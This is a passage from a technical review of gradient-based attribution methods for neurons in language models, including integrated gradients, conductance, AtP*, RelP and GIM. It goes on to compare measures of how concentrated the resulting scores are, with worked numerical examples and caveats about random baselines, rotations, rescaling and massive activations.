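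The straight line is a choice that the model does not determine. If we first raise c from 0 to 1 and then raise d, c gets the full credit of 1 and d gets none, and the scores still add up to 4. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to units with the same role and the same values. But methods that average over several paths can also satisfy this condition, and they can give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Averaging over both orders of switching the variables on gives each of them 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Mathematicians have since derived the straight-line method from other sets of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)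 notes that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Complete attribution scores can also fail to predict the effect of removing a unit. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that any complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes. The example has a mild version of this problem. The score for c is 0.5, but removing c alone has an effect of 0. Removing both units has an effect of 1, which matches the sum of their scores.

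The choice of baseline determines which units can have nonzero scores. With a zero baseline, e scores zero whatever its gradient, because its activation equals the baseline. With the second prompt as the baseline, the scores become 0, 2, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to 1.5, the difference between the two outputs. For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every token's input vector is zero. They concede that no real text produces such an input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. That argument is about the input layer, so it isn't a reason to treat zero as neutral for a hidden unit.

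### Integrating over hidden units

When we score a hidden unit y with integrated gradients, we have to choose what to vary along the path. Arora and colleagues distinguish three versions in current use, which can give different scores for the same unit.

One version, IG-activations, treats the unit as if it were an input. It sets y to values between its activation on the second prompt and its activation on the first, and averages the gradient:

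(y(x) − y(x′)) × average over k of ∂f(x; y = y_k)/∂y

If we overwrite only y, the score converges to the exact effect of patching y alone, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This corrects the score for a single saturated unit, but c and d still score zero, and each unit needs its own set of passes. If we move a whole layer's activations together, c and d score 0.5 each, and one set of passes scores every unit in the layer. Arora and colleagues' figure of ten backward passes is only possible if many units move at once, though their formula shows only one moving.

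A second version, IG-inputs, moves the input instead. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it for scoring connections, under the name EAP-IG. It interpolates between the token vectors of the two prompts, runs the model on each blend, and records the gradient at y. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in y:

(y(x) − y(x′)) × average over k of ∂f(x_k)/∂y

Conductance, the method of Dhamdhere and colleagues, moves the input in the same way but multiplies each gradient by the change in y during that step:

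Σ ∂f(x_k)/∂y × (y(x_k) − y(x_{k−1})), for k = 1 to m

The two formulas agree if y changes at a steady rate along the path. Suppose instead that c and d both rise to 1 in the first fifth of the path and stay there. Their sum reaches 1 after a tenth of the path, so the gradient is 1 for that tenth and 0 afterwards. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient of 0.1 by the total change of 1, so each unit scores 0.1. Conductance counts only the half of each unit's rise that happens while the gradient is 1, so each unit scores 0.5. The conductance scores add up to the pair's true effect, while the IG-inputs scores add up to a fifth of it. There is no reason to expect neurons in a deep network to change at a steady rate, so conductance looks like the better default.

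Researchers may have neglected conductance because it was slow to compute at first. Dhamdhere and colleagues defined it as a sum over all the input variables, and their implementation took so long that they limited one experiment to 100 images. The short formula above comes from *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018), which moves the sum inside the integral and uses the chain rule to reduce it to the rate at which y changes along the path. Conductance then takes about as long to compute as ordinary integrated gradients. Even so, Arora and colleagues report that recent benchmarks of gradient-based methods leave it out.

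Other researchers have tried to avoid saturation by changing the path. One such method, EAP-GP, did not outperform EAP-IG on either task tested in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026).

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the conductances in a hidden layer add up to the full change in output, a property called completeness, if everything passes through that layer. A transformer's MLP block does not meet this condition because the residual stream carries information around it, so the conductances of the block's neurons add up only to the part of the change that goes through them. Adding up conductances from different layers counts some effects twice, since a neuron in layer 5 and the layer-20 neuron it drives can both receive credit for the same change. The conductances of all the neurons therefore do not add up to a fixed total.

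### Cancellation and saturated attention

A score can also be too small because two large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit's activation u is 1, and the unit adds 10u to the output directly while a later layer subtracts 9u^1.1. Setting u to 0 would lower the output by 10 − 9 = 1. The gradient is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so gradient times activation gives 0.1. The linear approximation overstates the later layer's effect by only 10%, but this makes the total too small by a factor of ten.

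Kramár and colleagues identified this failure in 2024 and proposed a repair called GradDrop. GradDrop runs the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the model has four layers, u is in the first, and the subtraction happens in the third, the four scores are 0, 0.1, 10 and 0.1, and the result is 3.4. This is more than three times the true effect, but it is large enough to put u on the shortlist, and an ablation can then correct the estimate.

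In the model Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among units with any direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects is a convincing explanation. The third had no direct effect, so this cancellation can't have occurred there. Averaging over many prompts reduces the need for GradDrop, because effects that nearly cancel on one prompt usually don't on another.

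The other failure that Kramár and colleagues studied occurs in attention. A head scores each earlier position by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier one, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. Suppose there are only two earlier positions, and the first scores 8 higher than the second. Suppose also that replacing the first position's key with the one from the second prompt would make it score 8 lower than the second position. Its weight would fall from 0.9997 to 0.0003. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is about 0.0003, so the tangent predicts a fall of only 0.005. Because the softmax is so flat there, attribution patching missed many important queries and keys.

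For each query or key, their repair computes exactly what the attention weights would be after the swap, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Kramár and colleagues call the two repairs together AtP*.

Recomputing the softmax doesn't help when two positions carry the same information. If a head divides its attention equally between two copies of a word, removing one copy's score shifts its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. This is the same situation as c and d, and the recomputed effect is correctly close to zero. RelP and GIM, both from 2025, handle attention differently, and both need only one backward pass.

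### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the formula of attribution patching but changes the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the changes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that starts with the output and distributes it backwards through the network while keeping the total constant. Arora and colleagues developed the method independently at about the same time, and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. The score is:

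(h_i(x) − h_i(x′)) × ∂f_frozen(x)/∂h_i

Here f_frozen is a copy of the model that gives the same output on the prompt but treats certain factors as constants during the backward pass. With a zero baseline, h_i(x′) is zero, so the method needs no second prompt. The method has four rules for a model such as Llama 3.

| Operation | Forward pass | Change in the backward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation | x_i divided by the root mean square of x | Treat the root mean square as a constant |
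| SiLU in the gate | x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function | Treat σ(x) as a constant |
| Attention | Sum of value vectors times attention weights | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product in the gated MLP | Gate value times linear value | Halve the gradient to each factor |

The normalisation rule prevents scores from cancelling. For example, a residual vector of (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54. If the output is the first normalised coordinate, it equals 3/3.54 = 0.85. The ordinary gradient times activation is 0.54 for the first coordinate and −0.54 for the second. These add up to zero because scaling the whole vector leaves the normalised vector unchanged. If we freeze the root mean square, the scores are 0.85 and 0. These add up to the full output, but they don't reflect that a larger second coordinate reduces it.

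Freezing the sigmoid in the SiLU replaces the slope at the current point with the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. For example, the SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at an input of about −1.28. The ordinary gradient there is zero, so no attribution passes back through the gate. The frozen slope is σ(−1.28), or about 0.22, and multiplying it by the input gives the output of −0.28. The same method applies to models that use GELU, with a different S-shaped function in place of the sigmoid.

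We can treat the term min(c + d, 1) in the five-unit example the same way, although it isn't one of the operations on RelP's list. At c + d = 2 the term equals 1, so the line from the origin has a slope of 0.5, and the scores become 1, 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These scores equal the integrated gradients but take only one backward pass. The two methods agree because the slope of a line between two points on a curve equals the curve's average slope between them. Freezing therefore gives the same scores as integrated gradients for a single nonlinearity that outputs zero at zero. Through many layers the results differ, because the frozen factors depend on activations that would change along the path.

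The halving rule corrects for double counting, which would otherwise double a score every time a path crossed a gated block. Suppose a neuron's gate input is 2 and its linear value is 3. The SiLU of 2 is 1.76, so the neuron's activation is 5.28. With the sigmoid frozen, gradient times value is 5.28 for each of the two factors, so together they add up to twice the activation. Each factor gets full credit for the product because removing either one would bring it to zero. Halving the gradients gives each 2.64. Arora and colleagues prove the general case with Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Doubling the input to the frozen MLP block quadruples its output, so gradient times input adds up to exactly twice the output.

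With all four rules and a zero baseline, RelP satisfies completeness without numerical integration. This guarantee doesn't extend to a second prompt, because the frozen factors come from the first prompt and may differ on the second. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the changes make estimates of actual patching effects much more accurate, raising the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

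Replacing local slopes with slopes over a distance is an older idea. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input, so that credit can pass through a unit whose gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule doesn't hold for such slopes, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different scores, even though their gradients at the input are identical. The objection also applies to layer-wise relevance propagation, and therefore to RelP. It matters less for hidden units than for inputs, since two networks with different internals have different hidden units to score, but RelP's scores still depend partly on how its designers chose to split each operation into a frozen part and a live part.

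When the attention weights are frozen, no gradient reaches the queries and keys, so a neuron's score leaves out its influence on where later heads attend. Suppose a neuron's only effect is to mark the first noun in "The secretaries near the cars" so that a later head attends to it as the subject. That neuron would score exactly zero, no matter how much the model's prediction depended on it. Freezing the weights stops saturated attention from distorting the scores, but only by excluding the choice of positions altogether.

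The rules also don't prevent real effects of opposite sign from cancelling. Arora and colleagues partly address this when scoring connections between neurons by stopping the gradient through the MLP blocks in between. This separates the sending neuron's direct effect on the receiving neuron from effects that pass through other neurons.

### GIM

Gradient interaction modifications, or GIM, also changes the backward pass but keeps the route through the queries and keys. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, start from the problem of the two copied words, which they call attention self-repair. They show that the gradient for position j's attention score is:

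∂f/∂score_j = s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

In this formula, s_k is the attention weight on position k, and g_k is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. If all the positions with substantial weight have the same effect on the output, the differences g_j − g_k are zero and the gradient from the formula is close to zero.

GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which makes the attention weights more even. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the ordinary weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2, the value Edin and colleagues use, gives 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. If the first two positions carry the same information and the third carries something else, the first position's gradient has only one non-zero term, which involves the third position. The higher temperature makes that term several times larger, so the first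 position gets some credit for the joint effect of the first two.

GIM also freezes the normalisation factor, as RelP does, and halves gradients in three places: where the gate multiplies the linear value, where attention weights multiply value vectors, and where queries multiply keys. Edin and colleagues illustrate the query-key case with an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180, but input times gradient gives 360.

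Edin and colleagues acknowledge that these corrections are rough. Halving assumes that a component influences both factors of a product equally. If it affects only the query, its ordinary score was already right and halving makes it too small. The temperature method assumes that a change in one attention score always comes with changes in the others it interacts with, which won't hold for every input. They chose the method by experiment and leave to future work the question of when a joint effect is the right thing to estimate. They found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts depend on the thresholds they set for counting it, but self-repair is clearly common.

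### What each method costs

The pass counts below are for one prompt or one pair of prompts. L is the number of layers, m the number of integration steps, and n the number of units, counting each token position separately.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablating each unit in turn | n + 1 | 0 |
| Raw gradient, gradient times activation | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
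| AtP* | Up to 4 | About L |
| IG-inputs, conductance | About m | m |
| RelP | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| GIM | 2 | 1 |

On a ten-token prompt, Llama-3.1-8B has about 4.6 million neuron activations, so even integrating gradients over 300 steps takes thousands of times less compute than ablating each activation. The differences in compute among the gradient methods matter mainly in searches over many prompts.

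With integrated gradients, using more steps brings the scores closer to a well-defined integral, and the completeness check measures the remaining error. RelP and GIM have no such setting, because their frozen factors and halved gradients are fixed approximations. RelP's scores can add up perfectly while missing everything a neuron does through attention. Extra computation can reveal errors in RelP and GIM only if it is used to intervene on the units themselves.

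## Measuring how concentrated the scores are

All of these scoring methods produce one score per unit, or 14,336 scores at each token position for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A measure of concentration reduces these to a single number that shows whether a few units account for most of the total or many units share it. This number is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because it also depends on how many units there are, which axes we use, how each unit is scaled, and whether we average over prompts before or after computing it.

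### The norm ratio and the effective number of units

The norm ratio, which Saphra and Lopez applied to both activations and gradients, compares two ways of measuring the size of a vector of scores. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares:

norm ratio = √(Σ s_i²) / Σ |s_i|

Squaring gives large scores more weight, so the ratio is higher when a few units account for most of the total. If k units have equal scores and all the others have zero, the ratio is 1/√k. It ranges from 1/√n, when all n units have equal scores, to 1, when only one unit has a nonzero score. Multiplying every score by the same number does not change the ratio.

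The ratio is hard to read when many units share the total. Going from 10,000 equal scores to 5,000 raises it only from 0.010 to 0.014, while going from two to one raises it from 0.71 to 1. The effective number of units is easier to read:

effective number = 1 / (norm ratio)² = (Σ |s_i|)² / Σ s_i²

The effective number of scores is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It is the number of equal scores that would give the same ratio. Scores of 4, 1 and 1, for example, have an effective number of 6²/18 = 2.

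Applied to the five-unit network from the previous section, the two measures give the following results.

| Score | Values for a, b, c, d, e | Norm ratio | Effective number | Top unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 10, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.78 | 1.6 | a |
| Raw gradient | 0.1, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 0.71 | 2.0 | e |
| Gradient times activation | 1, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1.8 | b |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.59 | 2.9 | b |

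The first three ratios are similar, but each of these scores has a different top unit. The ratio depends only on the sizes of the scores, so shuffling them among the units would not change it. Equal ratios for activations and gradients are therefore no evidence that both are concentrated on the same units, so we have to compare the units directly.

Integrated gradients have the lowest ratio because they give c and d some credit for their joint effect. Gradient times activation gives both units a score of zero, so its scores look more concentrated, although the model and the prediction are the same. Any error or omission in the scores also affects the measure of concentration.

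The effective number also differs from the number of units we would have to keep to preserve most of the total. Suppose a layer has 14,336 units and the k-th largest score is proportional to 1/k. The effective number is about 63, but the top 63 units hold only 47% of the total, and reaching 90% takes about 5,200 units.

### How much small scores count

The effective number belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to small scores. Lopez (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, derives the family by turning the scores into shares, p_i = |s_i| / Σ |s_j|, which add up to one like probabilities. The effective number of order q is then:

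N_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

Ecologists use the same formula to count the species in a community when some are much more common than others. At q = 0, N_q is the number of non-zero scores. As q approaches 1, it becomes e raised to the power of the Shannon entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i. At q = 2, it is the effective number defined above, and as q goes to infinity, it becomes the total divided by the largest score. Raising q gives small scores less weight, so N_q falls or stays the same.

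The participation ratio, (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴, has the same form as the effective number but uses the squared scores, which gives small scores even less weight.

These measures can give very different results in a wide layer. Suppose one unit has a score of 100 and 10,000 others have scores of 0.01 each, so the small scores also add up to 100.

| Measure | Number of units |
| --- | --- |
| Count of non-zero scores | 10,001 |
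| Entropy-based number (q = 1) | 200 |
| Effective number (q = 2) | 4.0 |
| Total divided by largest score | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1.0 |

Every row correctly describes the same scores. If the small scores are numerical noise, the participation ratio is the most useful measure. If they are real and have the same sign, the 10,000 small units together contribute as much as the large one, and a value of 1.0 is misleading. Reporting two measures with different weightings would at least show the long tail.

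Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, argue that a measure should stay the same when all the values are rescaled, should change smoothly when the values do, and should ideally be readable as a count. Counting non-zero values doesn't meet the second condition, because a tiny value counts as much as a large one. They also used an algorithm to recover features from artificial data with a known number of active features, then tested several measures on the results. The total divided by the largest value was close to the true number when that number was below about 20, but levelled off above that, while the count of non-zero values was too high.

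Passing the scores through a softmax and taking the entropy of the result is common, but it fails the first test. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses this method to measure how concentrated a feature's effects are across the vocabulary. With scores of 1 and 2, the entropy-based number is 1.79. Doubling both scores reduces it to 1.44, although their relative sizes stay the same. Dividing the scores by the sum of their absolute values, as Lopez does, avoids this problem.

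Another option is to report the share of the total held by the k largest scores. This is easy to understand and identifies a definite set of units, but it ignores how the scores vary within that set. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) divide the sum of the squares of the largest 10% of values in the final residual vector by the sum of all the squares. They find that this share rises with task difficulty. For Qwen2.5-7B on 500 maths problems, this measure and two others each correlated with difficulty level at above 0.89 in absolute value, although the trend was noisy for individual problems.

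We can also fix a share of the total and count the units needed to reach it. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the fewest activations whose absolute values add up to a chosen fraction of the l1 norm, and set the rest to zero. They then find the largest proportion of activations they can remove while keeping 99% of the model's performance. This proportion tends to be higher in larger models. The procedure links how concentrated the activation values are to their effect on the output, which none of the formulas above does alone.

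### Counting units or measuring their share of the layer

Some measures describe the fraction of a layer that holds the scores instead of the number of units. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, rescales the norm ratio so that it always runs from 0, for equal scores, to 1, for a single non-zero score:

Hoyer score = (√n − Σ |s_i| / √(Σ s_i²)) / (√n − 1)

If ten units have equal scores and the rest score zero, the effective number is 10 whatever the size of the layer. The Hoyer score is 0.84 in a layer of 200 units and 0.98 in a layer of 14,336, because ten units are a much smaller fraction of the larger layer.

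The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, sorts the absolute scores from smallest to largest and gives the smallest ones the most weight:

Gini = 1 − 2 × Σ (s_(k) / Σ |s_i|) × (n − k + ½) / n

Here s_(k) is the k-th smallest absolute score. The index is 0 when all the scores are equal and 1 − 1/n when only one unit has a nonzero score.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 measures against six criteria, four of which come from the economics of inequality. Their results for the norm ratio, the Hoyer score, the Gini index and the inverse of the participation ratio follow, with one correction.

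| Criterion | Norm ratio | Hoyer | Gini | Inverse participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving some of a larger score to a smaller one lowers concentration | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to all scores lowers concentration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicating every unit has no effect | No | No | Yes | No |
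| Making one score ever larger eventually raises concentration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding units with a score of zero raises concentration | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Hurley and Rickard list the norm ratio as failing the third criterion, but their proof contains an algebra error. Adding 0.5 to each of the scores 1, 3 and 5 lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires, and the same holds for any set of unequal positive scores.

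Only the Gini index satisfies all six criteria, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it. But two of the criteria assume that we want to measure the share of units that matter, rather than their number. Duplicating every unit doubles the number without changing the share. Adding units that do nothing lowers the share without changing the number. The norm ratio fails both criteria because it measures the number, which is what we want when asking how many units a prediction relies on.

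Including units with a score of zero raises the Gini index and the Hoyer score but has no effect on the norm ratio. This difference matters when the architecture makes many scores zero. For example, last-layer neurons at earlier token positions always have a gradient of zero for the final prediction.

The participation ratio's failure on the first criterion is more troubling. Moving 0.01 from the middle score to the smallest makes scores of 0.3, 1 and 2 more equal, but the participation ratio falls from 1.523 to 1.518, which indicates slightly more concentration. The change is tiny, but it means small differences in this measure may have the wrong sign.

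Entropy satisfies none of the criteria in Hurley and Rickard's comparison, mainly because of the versions they tested. One isn't normalised, and another increases as scores become more equal, which is the opposite of what the criteria require. Lopez's entropy-based number, however, responds correctly to rescaling and to moving part of a larger score to a smaller one.

Even good measures can rank the same vectors differently, as the five-unit network shows.

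| Measure | Activation | Raw gradient | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective number | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Entropy-based number | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Participation ratio | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Hoyer score | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gini index | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Share of the top unit | 77% | 59% | 67% | 50% |

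All six measures rank integrated gradients as the least concentrated. Four rank activations as the most concentrated because of the one very large value. Entropy and the Gini index rank gradient times activation as the most concentrated, because they give more weight to the three small activations. A claim that one kind of score is more concentrated than another is safer if it holds for several measures.

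### What random scores look like

Random scores are not equal, so they look somewhat concentrated on any of these measures. A useful reference is a vector whose entries are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average square is 1. For n units, the l1 norm is therefore about 0.80n and the l2 norm about √n, so:

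norm ratio ≈ 1.25/√n

effective number ≈ 0.64n

The reference values differ greatly between a layer of 200 units, as in Saphra and Lopez's LSTM, and a layer of 14,336 MLP neurons, as in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | 200 units | 14,336 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm ratio | 0.089 | 0.0105 |
| Effective number | 127 | about 9,100 |
| Entropy-based number | 151 | about 10,800 |
| Participation ratio | 67 | about 4,800 |
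| Hoyer score | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Share of the largest 10% of scores | 26% | 26% |

We therefore can't directly compare raw norm ratios from layers of different widths. We would expect random scores in the smaller layer to give a ratio of 0.089. In the larger layer, the same ratio would mean an effective number of about 127, less than 1% of the units. Dividing the effective number by n, or using the Hoyer score or the Gini index, makes the comparison fairer.

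Shares based on squares also need a reference value. In a Gaussian vector whose coordinates all have the same distribution, the largest 10% of values by magnitude account for about 44% of the sum of squares. A share that large therefore does not by itself show that some coordinates differ systematically from the rest.

For a single Gaussian vector of 200 units, the norm ratio typically varies by about 2% between random draws, and by much less in wider layers. Even small departures from the reference are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. However, scores can depart from a Gaussian distribution for reasons that have little to do with a particular prediction.

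Gradient times activation will usually look more concentrated than either factor, even if the two are unrelated, because of the multiplication itself. For example, if activations and gradients are independent Gaussian vectors, each has an effective number of about 0.64n, while their product has an effective number of 0.64 × 0.64 × n, or about 0.41n.

The nonlinearity also concentrates the scores. ReLU sets about half of Gaussian inputs to zero, which halves the effective number to 0.32n. In a gated block with a ReLU gate, multiplying by a second random factor reduces it to 0.20n, and then multiplying by a random gradient reduces it further to 0.13n. That is about 1,850 of 14,336 units before any training. Models such as Llama use SiLU in the gate, so the exact numbers will differ, but 0.64n is clearly too high as a reference for their gradient-times-activation scores.

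### Rotating the axes

Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which lowers the norm ratio from 1 to 0.71. Rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so the l2 norm stays at 1, but the l1 norm rises to 1.41. The effect can be far greater in a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. A random rotation sends any vector to a random direction, so it would raise the effective number of a vector with a single non-zero coordinate from 1 to about 2,600.

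*SliceGPT* (2024) states as a theorem that such a rotation leaves a transformer's outputs unchanged if the surrounding matrices compensate for it. The normalisation step doesn't interfere because it divides the vector by its root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this fact to remove unusually large coordinates so that models can run at lower numerical precision.

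The theorem applies to RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama models, once we move its learned scale factors into the neighbouring matrices. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that we therefore have to move this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices first.

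In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the invariance on a trained 200-million-parameter model. Random rotations changed its test loss, which was about 3.02, by much less than training with a different random seed would.

Multiplying gradient by activation does not solve the problem. If the activation is (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, 0), the scores are 2 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation, the activation is (0.71, 0.71) and the gradient is (1.41, 1.41), so the scores are 1 and 1. The total is still 2, but the norm ratio falls from 1 to 0.71.

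Jin and colleagues measured the final residual vector, so their result also depends on the choice of axes. Their measure clearly rises with difficulty in the models they tested, but rotated versions of the same models could give the same answers without showing that trend. This objection doesn't apply to MLP neurons, because the nonlinearity fixes their axes.

### Rescaling a neuron

The scale of a gated MLP neuron is still arbitrary, and it affects the norm ratio. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1. We then rescale the first neuron's weights to make its activation ten times larger and its gradient ten times smaller, without changing the block's output.

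| Score | Before | Norm ratio | After | Norm ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 10, 1 | 0.91 |
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.1, 1 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times activation | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 1, 1 | 0.71 |

Activations now look concentrated on the first neuron and gradients on the second, although the model computes the same function as before. The product of each neuron's activation and gradient doesn't change. Hoyer faces the same ambiguity when factoring a matrix, because multiplying one factor by a number and dividing the other by it leaves their product the same. He removes the ambiguity by fixing the length of one factor.

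We can correct activations for scale by multiplying each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. This gives the size of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, which rescaling can't change. We can correct gradients by dividing them by the same length. Without such a correction, activations and gradients may differ in concentration partly because of the scales that training happened to produce.

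### A few huge coordinates

In many models, a few residual coordinates are so large that they determine any measure of activation concentration almost by themselves. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, coordinates 1415 and 2533 reach magnitudes in the thousands at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. Over 100 texts, the two largest values averaged about 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of only 141 and 83.

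Suppose the other 4,094 coordinates at such a token have an average magnitude of 0.3. Their absolute values add up to about 1,230, which is less than the absolute value of either of the two large coordinates. The effective number for the whole vector is then about 3.2, whatever the text is about.

The model does depend on these values. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in one layer, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Replacing the values with their averages hardly changed performance, so the model doesn't use them to distinguish one text from another. Concentrated activations can therefore reflect a real dependence that has nothing to do with the particular prediction.

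Removing the first token solves the problem only in some models. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations appear only at the first token, but in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Other coordinates, known as outlier features, have fairly large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

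Subtracting each coordinate's average and then dividing by its standard deviation puts the coordinates on a common scale. With subtraction alone, the largest coordinate in LLaMA2-7B would still dominate the differences between texts, because it varies by about 141 from text to text, while more typical coordinates vary by about 0.5. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, recommend this standardisation for measures of similarity between vectors. They found that one to three coordinates often dominated such measures and that these were not the coordinates that mattered most to the model's behaviour.

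According to *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), massive activations first appear inside an early MLP block, and the residual connections then carry most of them forward. Massive activations could therefore also dominate a measurement of the neurons in that block at certain tokens.

Training a model to have concentrated activations may make its concentration scores more misleading. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate internal channel for the answer. The massive activation at the first token formed again inside this channel, and a training penalty that encouraged sparsity made it stronger. A higher concentration score under such a penalty could simply mean that one constant value has grown.

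Attribution scores can also concentrate on the first token. *ADAG* (2026), which traces the inputs that influence each neuron, reports that in later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most of the attribution goes to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The paper suggests this happens because many attention heads place most of their weight on this token when they have little else to attend to. The method leaves the token out of its descriptions of neurons. A measure that included it would show strong concentration on a token that is the same in every prompt.

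### Averaging over prompts

With many prompts, we can either compute a norm ratio for each prompt and average the ratios, or average the scores across prompts and compute a single ratio. The two procedures measure different things, and either one can give the higher value.

| Scores on prompt 1 | Scores on prompt 2 | Mean of the two ratios | Ratio of the mean scores | Ratio of the mean absolute scores |
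| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

In the first row, each prediction depends on a single unit, but the units differ. Averaging the scores before measuring concentration hides how concentrated each prediction's scores are. In the second row, both predictions depend equally on two units, but the second unit's scores cancel when averaged, so the average looks perfectly concentrated. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this cancellation.

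To measure whether individual predictions rely on few units, we have to compute the ratio for each prediction before averaging. Saphra and Lopez do this for gradients, averaging the ratio over the occurrences of each word. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) similarly computes a Hoyer score for each token and layer and then averages over both. To measure whether many predictions rely on the same few units, we should average the absolute scores first and then compute the ratio.

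The order also affects how much each prompt counts. Uncertain predictions tend to dominate an average of raw gradients because their gradients are larger. The norm ratio doesn't depend on a gradient's overall size, so averaging the ratios weights every prompt equally.

If we take absolute values and divide each prompt's scores by their total before averaging, the ratio of the averaged scores can never be higher than the average of the ratios. A small gap between the two means that the same units have high scores on most prompts, while a large gap means that individual predictions are concentrated but rely on different units on different prompts.

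Averaging effective numbers across prompts gives a different result from averaging norm ratios. If one prompt has an effective number of 1 and another has 100, their norm ratios are 1 and 0.1. The average ratio is 0.55, which corresponds to an effective number of 3.3, while the average effective number is 50.5. Neither describes a typical prompt, so it is better to report the median and the spread.

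### Controls

The Gaussian reference takes no extra computation, but it applies to the scores of a single prompt. Averaging the absolute values of random scores over many prompts reduces the differences between units. With ten independent prompts, the expected effective number rises from 0.64n to about 0.95n. An averaged score vector with an effective number of 0.64n would therefore be more concentrated than expected by chance.

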